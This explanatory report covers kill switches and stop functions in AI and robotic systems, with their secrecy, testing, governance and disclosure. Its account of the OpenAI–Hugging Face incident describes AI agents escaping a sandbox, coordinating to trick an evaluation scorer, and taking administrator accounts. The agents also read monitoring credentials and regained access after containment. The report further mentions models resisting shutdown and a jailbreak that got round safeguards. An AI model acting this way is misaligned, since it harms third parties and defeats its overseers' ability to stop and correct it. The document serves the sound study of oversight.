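# Kill switches in AI and robotic systems: secrecy, testing, governance and disclosure

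## What is a kill switch in an AI or robotic system, and what about it can be secret?

A kill switch is any means of stopping a system quickly from outside its normal operation. In factories, it is often a red button on a machine. People now also use the term for a command sent from another city to immobilise a robot, and for whatever would halt a chatbot running on thousands of servers. A kill switch works only if somebody with the right to act notices the danger and the equipment responds. The term "stop function" refers to the hardware, software and procedure that together halt a system.

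Engineers have long used automatic systems to halt refineries and chemical plants when conditions turn hazardous. In *AI Kill Switches*, written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026) start from these systems and ask what an equivalent for AI would look like. One difficulty with the comparison is that stopping can itself do damage. A running chemical plant holds heat and pressure in check. In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Perez (2026) explains that cutting the power abruptly may cause the release that operators want to prevent, so they shut the plant down in a fixed order. They aim for a safe state, which is the condition a system must reach after a stop so that stopping does not cause harm.

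### The forms of stop function

The oldest form of kill switch is the emergency stop on a robot or other machine. Under ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), the international standard for this function, a single human action triggers the stop, so anyone within reach of the button can use it. The stop overrides every other operation and holds until a person resets it, and the reset must not restart the machine. Brakes and magnetic clamps may still need power, since a clamp that lets go drops its load, and the stop must not interfere with fire suppression or the release of trapped people. The *Glossary* of Universal Robots, a maker of robot arms, lists three ways to bring an arm to a safe standstill, with or without power. A category 0 stop removes power at once, and the arm may swerve off its path as each joint brakes. In a category 1 stop, the arm halts under control and then loses power.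 In a category 2 stop, it halts and keeps its power while the control system checks that it stays put. Under another ISO design rule, which is hard to carry over to AI, a person deciding whether to press the button should not have to consider what will follow.

Remote disable lets a maker, seller or authority stop a machine over a network, with or without the user's consent. RapidSOS, which sells technology to emergency services, advertises a remote kill switch that pauses a disruptive robot or parks it safely, and says it offers authenticated public-safety officials temporary control of the machine. Any remote stop depends on a signal getting through, so the designer also has to decide what the robot does when the link fails. The radio and location sensors should stay on after the stop so that somebody can find the robot and move it. The safe state for a pavement robot is out of the way,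 because standing still is not always safe. Futurism described two delivery robots in Hollywood that came face to face and stopped beside emergency responders who were attending to a man in crisis.

Some systems stop themselves without anyone sending a command. A self-destructing land mine explodes after a set time, and a self-deactivating one goes inert when its battery runs down. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) proposes a software counterpart. The designer gives an AI system the primary goal of being switched off and the secondary goal of doing useful work, then confines it so that a weak system cannot reach the primary goal and does the work instead. A system capable enough to break its confinement uses that capability to shut itself down, much as a valve opens at a set pressure. A level of capability thus triggers the shutdown, and no human makes a decision at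 that moment. Conitzer concedes that the manner of the shutdown matters too, because a system could end itself by destroying everything around it. Perez adds that the scheme protects people only if developers respond to the shutdown by ceasing to build stronger systems, which no engineer can guarantee.

Halting a software agent takes more ordinary measures. An agent is a model joined to a program that lets it act, for instance by running code or paying bills. Perez points out that the model only emits a request, and the program, which holds the passwords and digital keys, carries it out. Whoever controls the program can therefore revoke a credential, close an account or cut a connection, whatever the model produces. Several companies sell tools for this. Salesforce's MuleSoft has one that lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account, according to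 Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. CrowdStrike, a security company, launched another in November 2026 that lets an authorised administrator stop an agent, prevent its relaunch and bar it from the company network, according to TechRadar's *CrowdStrike launches 'AI kill switch' it claims can stop rogue agents*. So far, only the sellers' claims indicate how well either tool works against an agent that tries to evade it.

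Halting an agent does not stop or undo everything it has started. The agent may have handed work to sub-agents with their own access, which is why *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) sets out a scheme in which revoking one credential invalidates every credential derived from it. A halt also does not recall messages the agent has sent or cancel tasks it has scheduled with other services. A reasonable safe state for an agent would therefore include no live credentials, no queued tasks, an intact log, and a person in charge of any half-finished transaction. This list is only a proposal. Perez surveyed forty AI laws, standards and company frameworks and found that the EU's AI Act requires a halt "in a safe state" without defining one, and that no other instrument provides a definition.

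Withdrawing a hosted model cuts off every user at once. People mostly use the most capable models over the internet, on servers that the developer runs or rents, so the developer can refuse their requests. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, Perez recounts, and withdrew both models from everyone. Only the company could carry out the government's order. After such a withdrawal, a customer's program keeps running on the customer's own server with its earlier instructions still in force, but it receives no new answers from the model. If the customer is a hospital, the safe state has to include another way to do the model's work. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill that is not law, lists a move to a backup system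 or an earlier version among its possible measures. It also distinguishes four capabilities that people often call a "kill switch": stopping inference (the running of a trained model to produce outputs), ending user access, suspending particular accounts, and shutting the system down.

The bluntest method is to cut off computing power. A data-centre operator can disconnect the electricity or the network, and Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation told Hall, in *What even is an AI kill switch?*, that this is "probably technically trivial" at a local level. Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, suggested to Hall that each chip could run only while it receives a message from the authorities every minute. Whoever sends the messages would then control the switch. Feldgoise and colleagues observe that disconnecting one chip is a small matter, but disconnecting a data centre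 also stops unrelated work. Perez adds that a power cut may corrupt the logs that investigators need, and does not undo whatever the system has already done elsewhere. To reach a safe state, the operator would have to save the records and move essential services before cutting the power, which takes time in an emergency.

### Why a hosted model has no single plug

A factory machine sits in one place and draws on one power source. A hosted AI model is a large file of numbers, called weights, that the developer copies onto many groups of servers. When a user sends a request, software sends it to a copy with spare capacity. If someone unplugs one building, the requests go to another. Ben Bergen, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, San Diego, draws this contrast in KPBS's *Newsom signed an executive order to look into possible AI regulations*, noting that the servers may be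 in data centres around the world. The Indian Express (2026) points out that these centres also have backup systems designed to keep work going through an outage.

An agent is difficult to halt for reasons beyond geography, because different parties usually control the places where it could be stopped. Perez identifies six such places: the model, its connections to tools, the server that runs the agent's program, the servers that run the model, the chips, and the power supply. The model provider can stop the model from responding, but the program belongs to a customer and may run on a third company's cloud. Shutting down the program's server leaves the model running for everyone else, and somebody may restart the program on another machine.

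A developer can stop a model it hosts, even though there is no physical plug to pull. It can do this administratively as long as it controls the servers and the software that admits requests. Anthropic withdrew its two models without sending an engineer to a data centre, because it controlled access to all the copies it served. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly describes an off switch as a practical safeguard for a model on known infrastructure, but a doubtful one when the dangerous activity has spread beyond that infrastructure or when essential services depend on it.

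Releasing the weights removes the administrative stop as well. Anyone who downloads the file can run the model on their own hardware, copy it, alter it and pass it on, and the developer has no account to close. Taking the file off a public website prevents new downloads from that site but does not affect existing copies. Legislators have written bills with this limit in mind. California's S.B. 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required a capability for "full shutdown", but Perez notes that the definition covered only the model and the derivatives under the developer's control. The federal bill likewise addresses companies that offer a system through a hosted service or a similar channel. Copies in other hands can be stopped only through the hardware they run on, which requires either the owner's cooperation or a control already built into the chips. If a hosted model's weights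 were stolen, the developer would have the same problem with the stolen copy.

### Five things to publish or withhold

To call a kill switch "secret" is ambiguous, because there are at least five separate things that an operator might publish or withhold:

- its existence, that is, whether the system has a stop function at all;
- its mechanism, or how the stop works;
- its credentials, the codes and keys that trigger it;
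- the authority to use it, meaning who may do so and in what circumstances;
- its test record, showing when the operator has tried it and with what result.

Operators have sometimes kept quiet even about the existence of a stop control. Perez reports that Washington's transit authority once avoided drawing attention to the stop buttons on its escalators, for fear that pranksters would press them and riders would fall. It put up prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider. Near Boston, in February 2026, passers-by left a man trapped for more than twenty minutes beside a marked stop button, and he later died. The local authority then ran a campaign about the buttons, and when the same escalator caught a second rider in July, somebody stopped it within about two minutes. These two accidents cannot prove that the campaign made the difference, but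 they suggest that a stop button can be formally public and still be unknown to the people who need it.

The case for hiding the mechanism is stronger, but it depends on who might want to defeat the stop. In 2017 investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found Triton, malware that could reprogram the controllers that bring the plant to a safe state. An AI system may itself try to defeat the stop. Bergen told KPBS that a model might detect the code behind a kill switch and disable it as an obstacle to its task. For factory machinery, by contrast, ISO publishes the design principles of the emergency stop. The case for keeping credentials secret is clearer. Perez cites an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and transferred its administrative privileges at the request of a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's. Verifying the stranger's identity would have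 protected the agent better than keeping the stop procedure secret.

A delivery robot with a remote stop shows how the five can be separate. Serve Robotics runs pavement robots that navigate mostly on their own while remote operators watch the fleet and step in when needed. The international standard for industrial robots, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), excludes military robots, as well as service robots in places open to the public. The public therefore can't use it to find out how such a machine must stop, and depends on the operator for that information. The company has a plan for briefing emergency services, and Diaz's *Introducing Our First Responder Interaction Plan (FRIP)* lists the questions they tend to ask, including how the robots know when to stop and what redundancies they have.

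The operator of such a robot could safely disclose that a remote stop exists, who may request one and how, and its test record, including how many trial stops it made, how many failed and how long the robot took to come to rest. The format of the stop command, its route over the network and the keys that authenticate it can all stay confidential. Tesla's *Robotaxi First Responder Interaction Plan* offers a model for publishing the request procedure. An official who needs to redirect one of the company's driverless taxis phones a support line and gives a name, an agency and a badge number. Companies in this business have already discussed failures in public. GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say* reports that after two collisions in March, Serve's chief executive blamed one on the simultaneous failure of three sensors, and a vice president of Coco Robotics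 attributed the other partly to operator judgement. These were explanations of crashes, not test records, but neither gave a stranger a way to commandeer a robot.

The separation is imperfect. A test record that named the streets where the stop signal failed would help a thief, so the operator might publish totals and withhold the locations. An impostor could also learn whom to impersonate from published rules about who may ask for a stop, and a badge number alone would offer little protection. The operator would need a further check on the caller, and would be wise to keep the details of that check secret.

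AI developers and armed forces face much the same choices, with higher stakes and less willing audiences. Which of the five do they publish without being asked, and could a buyer discover a remote disable function that the seller has hidden? Has anyone shown that these stops work, and how recent must a test be for others to rely on it? When a developer, a cloud company and a customer each control part of a system, who may order it stopped, and does any law decide this? Rival states face a further problem. A government that announces it can stop its own weapons may reassure an adversary or give it the idea of stopping them first. What could the adversary check without learning how to stop the weapons itself?

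## Have AI companies' stop functions been tested, in drills or in real incidents?

AI companies have used their stop functions in real incidents, and two cases from the summer of 2026 have detailed public timelines. There is much less evidence of drills. Because the company chooses when to hold a drill, a good result shows only that the equipment works and that staff know the procedure. In an incident, someone must first notice the problem and then decide that it justifies a stop, and OpenAI had trouble doing both that summer.

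### What companies have told a survey about drills

A panel of experts graded nine AI companies for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, a nonprofit, also sent the companies a questionnaire, and five replied: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese developer Z.ai. The institute asked which parts of an emergency response each company had in place. The options included, for the past twelve months, a full live drill or simulation, a successful test of returning a model to an earlier version worldwide, and a successful test of restricting what a model can do, such as by removing its web browsing.

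Z.ai ticked every option, but it gave no date for its drill and did not say what the drill covered or how it went. OpenAI chose "other" and wrote that it can roll back a model worldwide and restrict its functions. As proof, it cited a real case from 2025, when it withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o too flattering. Anthropic also chose "other" and linked to its safety policy, compliance framework and transparency pages. Google DeepMind and Meta appear to have left the question blank.

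So none of the five companies gave the survey the date, scope and result of a shutdown exercise. Companies may still have rehearsed a shutdown in private or reported an exercise in another document, and the institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026.

The question also leaves out the hardest case, which is halting hundreds of agents in the middle of their work or taking a model offline with nothing to replace it. A company could truthfully tick every box without having practised either. A rollback swaps one version of a model for another, and a restriction leaves the model running with fewer abilities. OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o is limited evidence for the same reason, since it shows that the company can reverse a release at a time of its own choosing, when nothing is interfering.

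There are better figures on whether a company's monitors detect trouble, which has to happen before anyone can order a stop. Axios's report on kill switches describes a test in which Anthropic ran its automated monitoring ten times against 40 simulated attacks. Half of the attacks went undetected in all ten runs, and the monitors caught only 8 of the 40 every time. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, then spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system and found several previously unknown weaknesses. These results help outsiders judge detection, but not how long Anthropic would take to halt an agent after detecting a problem.

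### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. Two days later Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called US officials about a report in which Amazon researchers had got round the safeguards, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

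Accounts differ on how much warning Anthropic had the next day, Friday 12 June. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to get the company to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said that the government telephoned at 1 p.m. Eastern and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat. The models were still up when the 90 minutes ended. A written order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Users had lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m.

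The order to bar foreign nationals took effect immediately and covered Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) attributes the total withdrawal partly to that immediacy, because the company could not reliably check nationality in real time. Its other models stayed online, so Anthropic could withdraw a single model at short notice but could not reliably block only foreign nationals from using it.

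Switching the models off took an evening, but agreeing on the terms for restoring them took nearly three weeks. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to a first set of users, more than 100 US companies and federal agencies according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic reopened Fable to users worldwide on 1 July. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. By Anthropic's account, the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also flags more harmless coding requests.

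The episode shows that a developer can take a widely used model offline within five hours of a written order. The technical step may be much faster. Anthropic's leaders were still talking to the administration after they learned that controls were coming, and the company did not disclose in either statement when its staff began the withdrawal. The conditions were also easy, because Anthropic only had to stop accepting requests and the model did not resist the shutdown. The company did not describe what happened to tasks that customers' agents were partway through when the model stopped answering. Interrupting those tasks abruptly could do real damage, but there is no public information on whether it did.

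### The break-in at Hugging Face

Stopping agents that were already at work proved much harder. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of two models, an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol, on a set of problems called ExploitGym. The agents ran without the safeguards OpenAI puts on its products, in a sandbox meant to isolate them from the internet. They got out and broke into Hugging Face, a repository for AI models and datasets. OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to study the agents' behaviour. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), the two organisations found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on a board they had improvised, and that 700 of them joined the attack. The agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could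 trick it.

Most of the dates below come from the technical report OpenAI published in August. The date Hugging Face shut the agents out comes from the company's own timeline, as described in Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A security tool alerts OpenAI to scanning inside its research network. Staff trace it to an ExploitGym run and advise that the run need not stop. |
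| 4–7 July | Agents overload an internal store of software packages. OpenAI finds that they have taken administrator control of it, takes it offline and revokes their credentials. Testing resumes on 7 July. |
| 8–9 July | Agents find a new route to the internet. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems. Hugging Face cuts off their access on 13 July. |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion. OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether its own data is affected. |
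| 19 July | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual account activity in its research systems. |
| 20 July | OpenAI stops the ExploitGym runs and connects its agents to the break-in. |
| 23–25 July | OpenAI reports all work with the research model's family shut down and locks away the weights. It then stops all training and inference on the model and its derivatives. |
| 29 July | OpenAI finds one more version of the model in use and shuts it down. |

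Hugging Face ended the intrusion into its systems but, as Perez points out, did not know at the time where it came from. It could only shut the agents out. They ran on servers that OpenAI controlled, where the evaluations continued for another week. On 19 July agents took control of a machine underneath their test environment and spread into connected systems. This activity inside OpenAI's network set off the alert that led to the shutdown.

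On 20 July, OpenAI identified its own agents as the intruders, seven days after Hugging Face had cut them off and four days after the public announcement. OpenAI staff had found Hugging Face passwords and keys in files that the agents had stored with an outside service, and they asked Hugging Face to revoke them. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Hugging Face replied that it had already done so, and OpenAI then realised that both companies were investigating the same incident.

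OpenAI could have stopped the run much earlier. The alert of 27 June came two weeks before the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems. The responders knew that agents were using the software store as a message board and as a route through the network, but they judged a stop unnecessary. OpenAI already had a procedure for AI incidents, and by early June it had told the Future of Life Institute that it had escalation thresholds, response leads and on-call staff. OpenAI now concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

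A week later, OpenAI intervened in part. It removed a tool that the agents had abused, fixed the known weaknesses and let testing resume. The leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand that agents were coordinating. Within about a day of the restart, agents had a new way to leave messages and had begun to reach the internet again. Removing one route delayed the agents only briefly, because agents with the same task and abilities kept looking for others.

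To complete the shutdown on 20 July, OpenAI's responders had to terminate six programs that the agents had started, disable 311 storage areas that had carried the agents' messages and delete 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. Anything left behind was a danger, because the day before, agents running on a different model had regained administrator access using key material that earlier agents had left in shared storage. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that the agents read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, including sensor credentials from its security-monitoring tool, which an agent could use to try to avoid being stopped.

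In June, Anthropic had to block a single point that every customer's request passed through. OpenAI had to find everything its agents had started, in systems where nobody had meant them to be, while another company shut them out from its side. A developer that can withdraw a product in an evening may still need days to be sure that its own agents have stopped. Nine days passed between OpenAI's first containment measures and the shutdown of the last known version of the model, though for most of that time the intrusion was no longer active and the company was making sure it had ended.

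The evidence about the shutdown comes almost entirely from OpenAI. Forlini reports that the company asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, which leaves out the decision of 27 June and all of the response after 19 July. OpenAI says that outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, validated key findings, but it hired those advisers itself. The incident also took place in a research environment, so it is weak evidence about agents that customers use with the normal safeguards on. However, Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta have since said that their models also hacked real systems during pre-release testing.

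### OpenAI's revised shutdown process

OpenAI has since rebuilt the way it raises an alarm and acts on it. This account relies on the company's own description, published in an August report when parts of the system were still unfinished. The first change is to monitor more of its models' runs. Many models reason in text before they act, and a second AI system can read this text, called a chain of thought, for signs of cheating, sabotage or attempts to get round security. OpenAI already did this for the agents that write its code, but had paid less attention to research runs such as ExploitGym. It now aims to cover every run in which a model has access to tools.

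When the monitor flags something, OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes. The most serious alerts page them at any hour. If the staff can't conclusively establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Up to an hour might therefore pass between detection and pause, even if everyone meets the target. That would still have been quick enough in July, when the agents spent days getting into Hugging Face.

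The 30-minute rule changes the default, which matters more than its speed. On 27 June the responders let the run continue because they found no reason to stop it that satisfied them. The new rule requires them to pause a run unless the alert is false. The June alert was genuine, so staff should have paused the run under this rule whether or not they thought the behaviour serious. Tired or busy people could still call a real alert false, and a rule that halts a lot of harmless research will put them under pressure to do so.

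OpenAI is also building software that would end an evaluation if nobody answers the page within a short time, and a tool that would let responders halt every run of a given type across the company. According to Axios, its stated goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". Research runs are a sensible place to begin, because halting a test by mistake wastes some time and computing power, whereas halting a model that a hospital depends on could hurt people. Axios reports that Anthropic has concentrated more on testing whether its monitors can spot sabotage than on shutting systems down automatically.

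OpenAI also says that a new protocol will specify who may pause or end an activity, who may isolate a system and who must approve its return to service. Approving a restart deserves as much care as ordering a stop, because the attack on Hugging Face began in the week that testing resumed.

OpenAI claims that its current monitoring, had it been running at the time, would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may well be true, but the company revised the monitoring after studying this incident, and a system that detects the last attack could miss a different one. A more convincing test would use attacks that the monitor's designers had not seen, with an outside group scoring the results. Even then, a day's warning helps only if people act on it, and in June they had two weeks' warning.

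### How often anybody stops a harmful AI system

Two incidents at two American companies cannot show what usually happens. Perez tried to find out by going through the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near harms involving AI. He used the May 2026 version, which predates both the withdrawal of Anthropic's models and the break-in at Hugging Face. He set aside 80 incidents to develop his method and had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, separately classify the other 1,400. He then dropped the cases in which AI played only an incidental part, which left 1,213. For each, the models recorded what had stopped the system, if anything had, and whether a stop would have been feasible. He settled the models' disagreements by a fixed procedure and decided many of the hard cases himself.

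In 972 of the 1,213 incidents, or about 80%, nothing stopped the system. Perez does not count a withdrawal made after the harm was complete. For example, he recorded no stop when a security robot in a shopping mall ran into a small child in 2016 and then resumed its patrol, although the mall put its robots away within days. Institutions made most of the 241 stops he did find. Companies withdrew products, agencies and courts issued orders, and platforms or cloud providers cut systems off. Only 32 stops, fewer than 3% of all the incidents, came from a technical cut-off inside the system, which is what most people picture when they hear "kill switch".

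The 80% is best read as a description of publicly reported harm, not as a failure rate for kill switches. A database of harms will contain few successful stops, because a system halted before it hurts anyone seldom makes the news. Much of the reported harm comes from deepfakes, defamation and biased decisions, where there is often no single moment at which stopping the system would have helped.

Perez then asked why the 972 systems had kept going. In 340 cases somebody could have stopped the system but did not, which is roughly what happened at OpenAI on 27 June. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but something essential was missing. He judged the gap to be legal or institutional in 506 cases, meaning that the technical means existed but nobody had the authority to use them or to make others do so. For example, researchers and litigants documented errors in COMPAS, a program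 that American courts used to predict reoffending, but no court or agency halted it. In the remaining 126 cases the gap was technical, as with a Tesla on Autopilot that drove under a lorry in 2016 because its cameras had not distinguished the trailer from a bright sky.

This result depends on how one classifies fake images and other harmful content that spreads across platforms. Perez counted those cases as legal gaps, reasoning that what was missing was a duty to act and a remedy that works across borders. He acknowledges that nobody can reliably screen such content in advance, and that a reader who gives this more weight would class many of the cases as technical gaps. He also has no measure of how often his two coders agreed on whether a gap was legal or technical. On the broader question of whether a stop was feasible, they agreed only about 60% of the time before he resolved the differences.

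The pattern reverses for agentic systems, which Perez defines as systems that pursue a goal over several steps and act on the world with little supervision. Where such a system lacked a stop, the missing element was technical in 30 cases and legal in only 5. Of those 30 cases, 15 involved vehicles, 8 involved robots and only 6 involved software agents. The finding suggests that people often lack the means to halt a moving machine in time, but it is weak evidence about agents that run on a company's servers, such as those at OpenAI. The July incident is better evidence about them. Perez also had not planned this comparison in advance, and the coders were less consistent about how autonomous a system was than about what had stopped it.

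People stopped agentic systems in 32% of incidents, compared with 18% for systems with no such autonomy. Perez cannot tell whether this is because institutions are warier of autonomous systems or because those systems are more dangerous. Some models have interfered with their own shutdown in controlled experiments, but among the 1,213 incidents Perez found only two that he would class as resistance. In 2022 a driverless Cruise taxi pulled away from a police officer who had stopped it, and in 2025 the chatbot Grok kept inserting a political theme into unrelated answers despite its operators' first attempts to correct it.

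## What do AI developers disclose unasked about stopping their systems?

AI developers disclose much more about past accidents than about how they would stop a system during a future one. OpenAI published a detailed technical report on the Hugging Face break-in, including the warnings its staff misjudged. But few outsiders could have used the company's earlier publications to predict what those staff would do, and the same is true of its competitors.

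A practice counts as a norm here if most developers follow it, expect one another to follow it, and criticize those that don't. Frequency alone isn't enough, because a company that publishes something only while it is convenient may stop next year. Plans and incidents need to be judged separately, because a plan commits the company to future conduct, while an incident report describes what has already happened and is much easier for companies to write.

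### Promises to hold a model back

Most of what developers have published concerns a decision made before any emergency. In a safety framework, a company describes the dangerous abilities it tests for and what it will do if a model has them, which may include delaying or withdrawing the model. Staff can take days or weeks over that decision. To stop a model that is already running, developers need to know who may order the halt, which passwords and connections to disable first, and what to do about half-finished work. A company could keep every promise to delay a dangerous release and still not know how to halt hundreds of agents outside working hours.

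Developers came closest to a common promise at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, where sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They agreed to publish how they would test their models for severe risks and reduce those risks, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds they had set. Four more companies joined later. By December 2025 twelve companies had published a policy, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, but no Chinese developer. Publishing a policy had become common among the signatories and might have grown into a norm.

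Reviewers who graded companies for the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all since weakened or abandoned the pledges in their frameworks to pause unilaterally if a model approached a danger threshold. Some now make a pause depend on what their competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes a voluntary system that began to erode before governments had replaced it with anything durable.

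Anthropic rewrote its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company dropped its pledge to pause development when it lacks adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. A rival or customer relying on the earlier version would have misjudged what Anthropic would do in 2026, but Anthropic made the change openly, so anyone who checked could correct the mistake.

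The frameworks are also vague about who can order a stop. At OpenAI, the company's leaders can override the Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviews whether safeguards are good enough. The institute's reviewers could not tell which body at Google DeepMind, if any, could halt a deployment without senior executives' agreement. Meta has added provisions on loss of control to its framework, but the reviewers urged it to create a way to audit whether staff follow them. At xAI, they found no procedure connecting a breached threshold to a decision about deployment, so the thresholds have no practical effect. A company could publish who has the authority to order a stop with little risk.

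Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek have published no framework, according to the same review. The reviewers gave Z.ai some credit for its incident-response arrangements but criticised it for leaving the larger dangers to government guidance. Z.ai mentioned its emergency drill only in reply to the institute's questionnaire, so the claim is weak evidence of what the company discloses unasked.

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of an industry-wide slowdown or pause within days of each other, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause too. The institute points out that every such call depends on several well-funded companies, in the United States, China and elsewhere, stopping at the same time on identical terms that others can verify. No company offered to go first, and none defined what would trigger the pause or who would decide that it was over. Because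 these proposals concern an agreement among developers, a customer can't learn from them whether a particular company can halt one of its own models at short notice.

### Plans for stopping a model that is already running

Future of Life Institute's *Internal Monitoring and Control Interventions* (2025) records no public control plan, meaning a plan for keeping a company's own models in check inside the company, for either Anthropic or OpenAI as of November 2025. Anthropic had promised that once AI could fully do the work of its junior researchers, it would set out the main risks from misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, and explain how it had reduced them. OpenAI had promised stronger safeguards against misalignment before it used a model with "High" cybersecurity abilities on a large scale internally. Both companies were describing conditions for using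 a powerful model, and neither explained in its promise what staff would do if such a model misbehaved.

In August 2026, Guidelight AI Standards, an organisation that promotes safe practices in frontier AI development, assessed Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta and xAI. Among other things, it looked for a containment plan, which a company writes in advance and activates when it detects that a model is trying to get round human control. According to Inc. Russia's account of Guidelight's definition, the plan should specify which access rights staff will revoke, who may keep working with the model and on what terms, and when staff must take it offline entirely. Guidelight concluded that most of the five companies had neither published nor demonstrated such a plan.

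The containment plan was one of six priority practices that Guidelight took from its own standard for controlling AI systems. Others included logging and monitoring what systems do inside the company, suspending work after a rise in flagged behaviour, and having independent parties check the arrangements. OpenAI scored highest, with 3 out of 5, according to Assodigitale's *Studio* (2026), while Anthropic and Meta scored lowest for publishing a containment plan. Guidelight noted that Anthropic's August risk report did not mention restricting a model's deployment.

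OpenAI earned its mark mostly for past actions. It suspended or ended work, including internal development and training, several times after security incidents, and described the steps it required before restarting. Guidelight found no formal public plan for future cases of misalignment. Steven Adler, Guidelight's chief scientist and a former OpenAI safety researcher, linked OpenAI's better mark to the Hugging Face episode, after which the company explained more about how it isolates a misbehaving model.

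This way of scoring favours companies that have had a public accident, because they have a stoppage to describe. Anthropic did withdraw two models in one evening in June, but on a government's order. The marks are therefore a poor guide to which company could stop a model fastest. Guidelight used only public material and did not claim that a company without a published plan has no internal one. Its assessment does show how little an outsider can check, and relying on public material is a strength for that purpose.

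The companies' replies leave the matter open. A Google spokesperson said the assessment did not reflect the full range of the company's safety measures, but did not answer when asked whether Google had an unpublished containment plan. Meta declined to say whether it had one and referred to its existing system for assessing risks. OpenAI said it has a process for restricting a model's permissions, suspending its work, limiting its release or taking it offline, and that it has used this process. OpenAI's reply is the most informative because outsiders can compare it with a real case, but OpenAI did not say what would trigger each step.

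OpenAI has since disclosed a little more in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026. The document covers how the company contains models during research and monitors them in use, and it includes a section on incident response and disclosure.

Publishing a containment plan is not yet a norm. Most of the five companies in Guidelight's comparison do not publish one, and advocacy groups and outside reviewers criticize them for it. Competitors have not criticized Anthropic or Meta for the omission in these exchanges, and would have little standing to do so. Publishing a general safety framework is much closer to a norm, but California has required it of large developers since the start of 2026, so it is getting harder to tell which would do so unasked.

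### Stop controls in the agents people can buy

Users of an AI agent also need to know whether they can stop it themselves. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) records what developers had made public about 30 widely used agents by the end of 2025. They include chatbots that can act on websites, agents built into web browsers, and tools businesses use to automate routine work. The researchers found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents. They found none for four others that act without supervision: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot's Breeze, IBM's watsonx and n8n.

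An agent may have a stop button even if its developer does not describe one. Staufer and colleagues read documentation, websites and demonstrations but did not run experiments on the agents. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, and only four of the 30 replied with substantive comments. The others either had nothing to correct or did not think the matter worth their time.

Even when a developer documents how to stop its agents, the control may be cruder than users would like. On some business platforms, users can only stop every agent at once or withdraw the whole deployment. A company with one agent sending wrong invoices would then also have to halt the agents that answer its customers, and might hesitate for longer than it should. The researchers found that once a user has given an instruction to either of two browser agents, Perplexity's Comet and the one from Browser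 Use, the user cannot easily step in until the agent has finished.

HubSpot's Breeze is a case where neither the developer nor the customer may take full responsibility. A business builds its agent from templates, and the agent must ask for approval before it acts by default. The business can also set the agent to start automatically when a record changes, and it may then work in the background without asking anyone. Customers cannot inspect the underlying model, and they may use it in ways HubSpot did not foresee. HubSpot publishes its compliance certificates and reports that a security firm tested the product for weaknesses, but it doesn't give the methods or results. A buyer would not learn from any of this how to halt an agent that had started automatically.

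Developers disclosed much more about stop controls than about safety tests. For 25 of the 30 agents, Staufer and colleagues found no published results from the developer's own safety testing, and for 23 they found no information about testing by outsiders. This is probably because a stop button is a product feature, which customers look for in the manual and a seller loses nothing by describing. Documenting stop options is therefore common practice, but that doesn't show that developers expect it of one another. Sellers have no similar commercial reason to publish test results that would show whether the button works.

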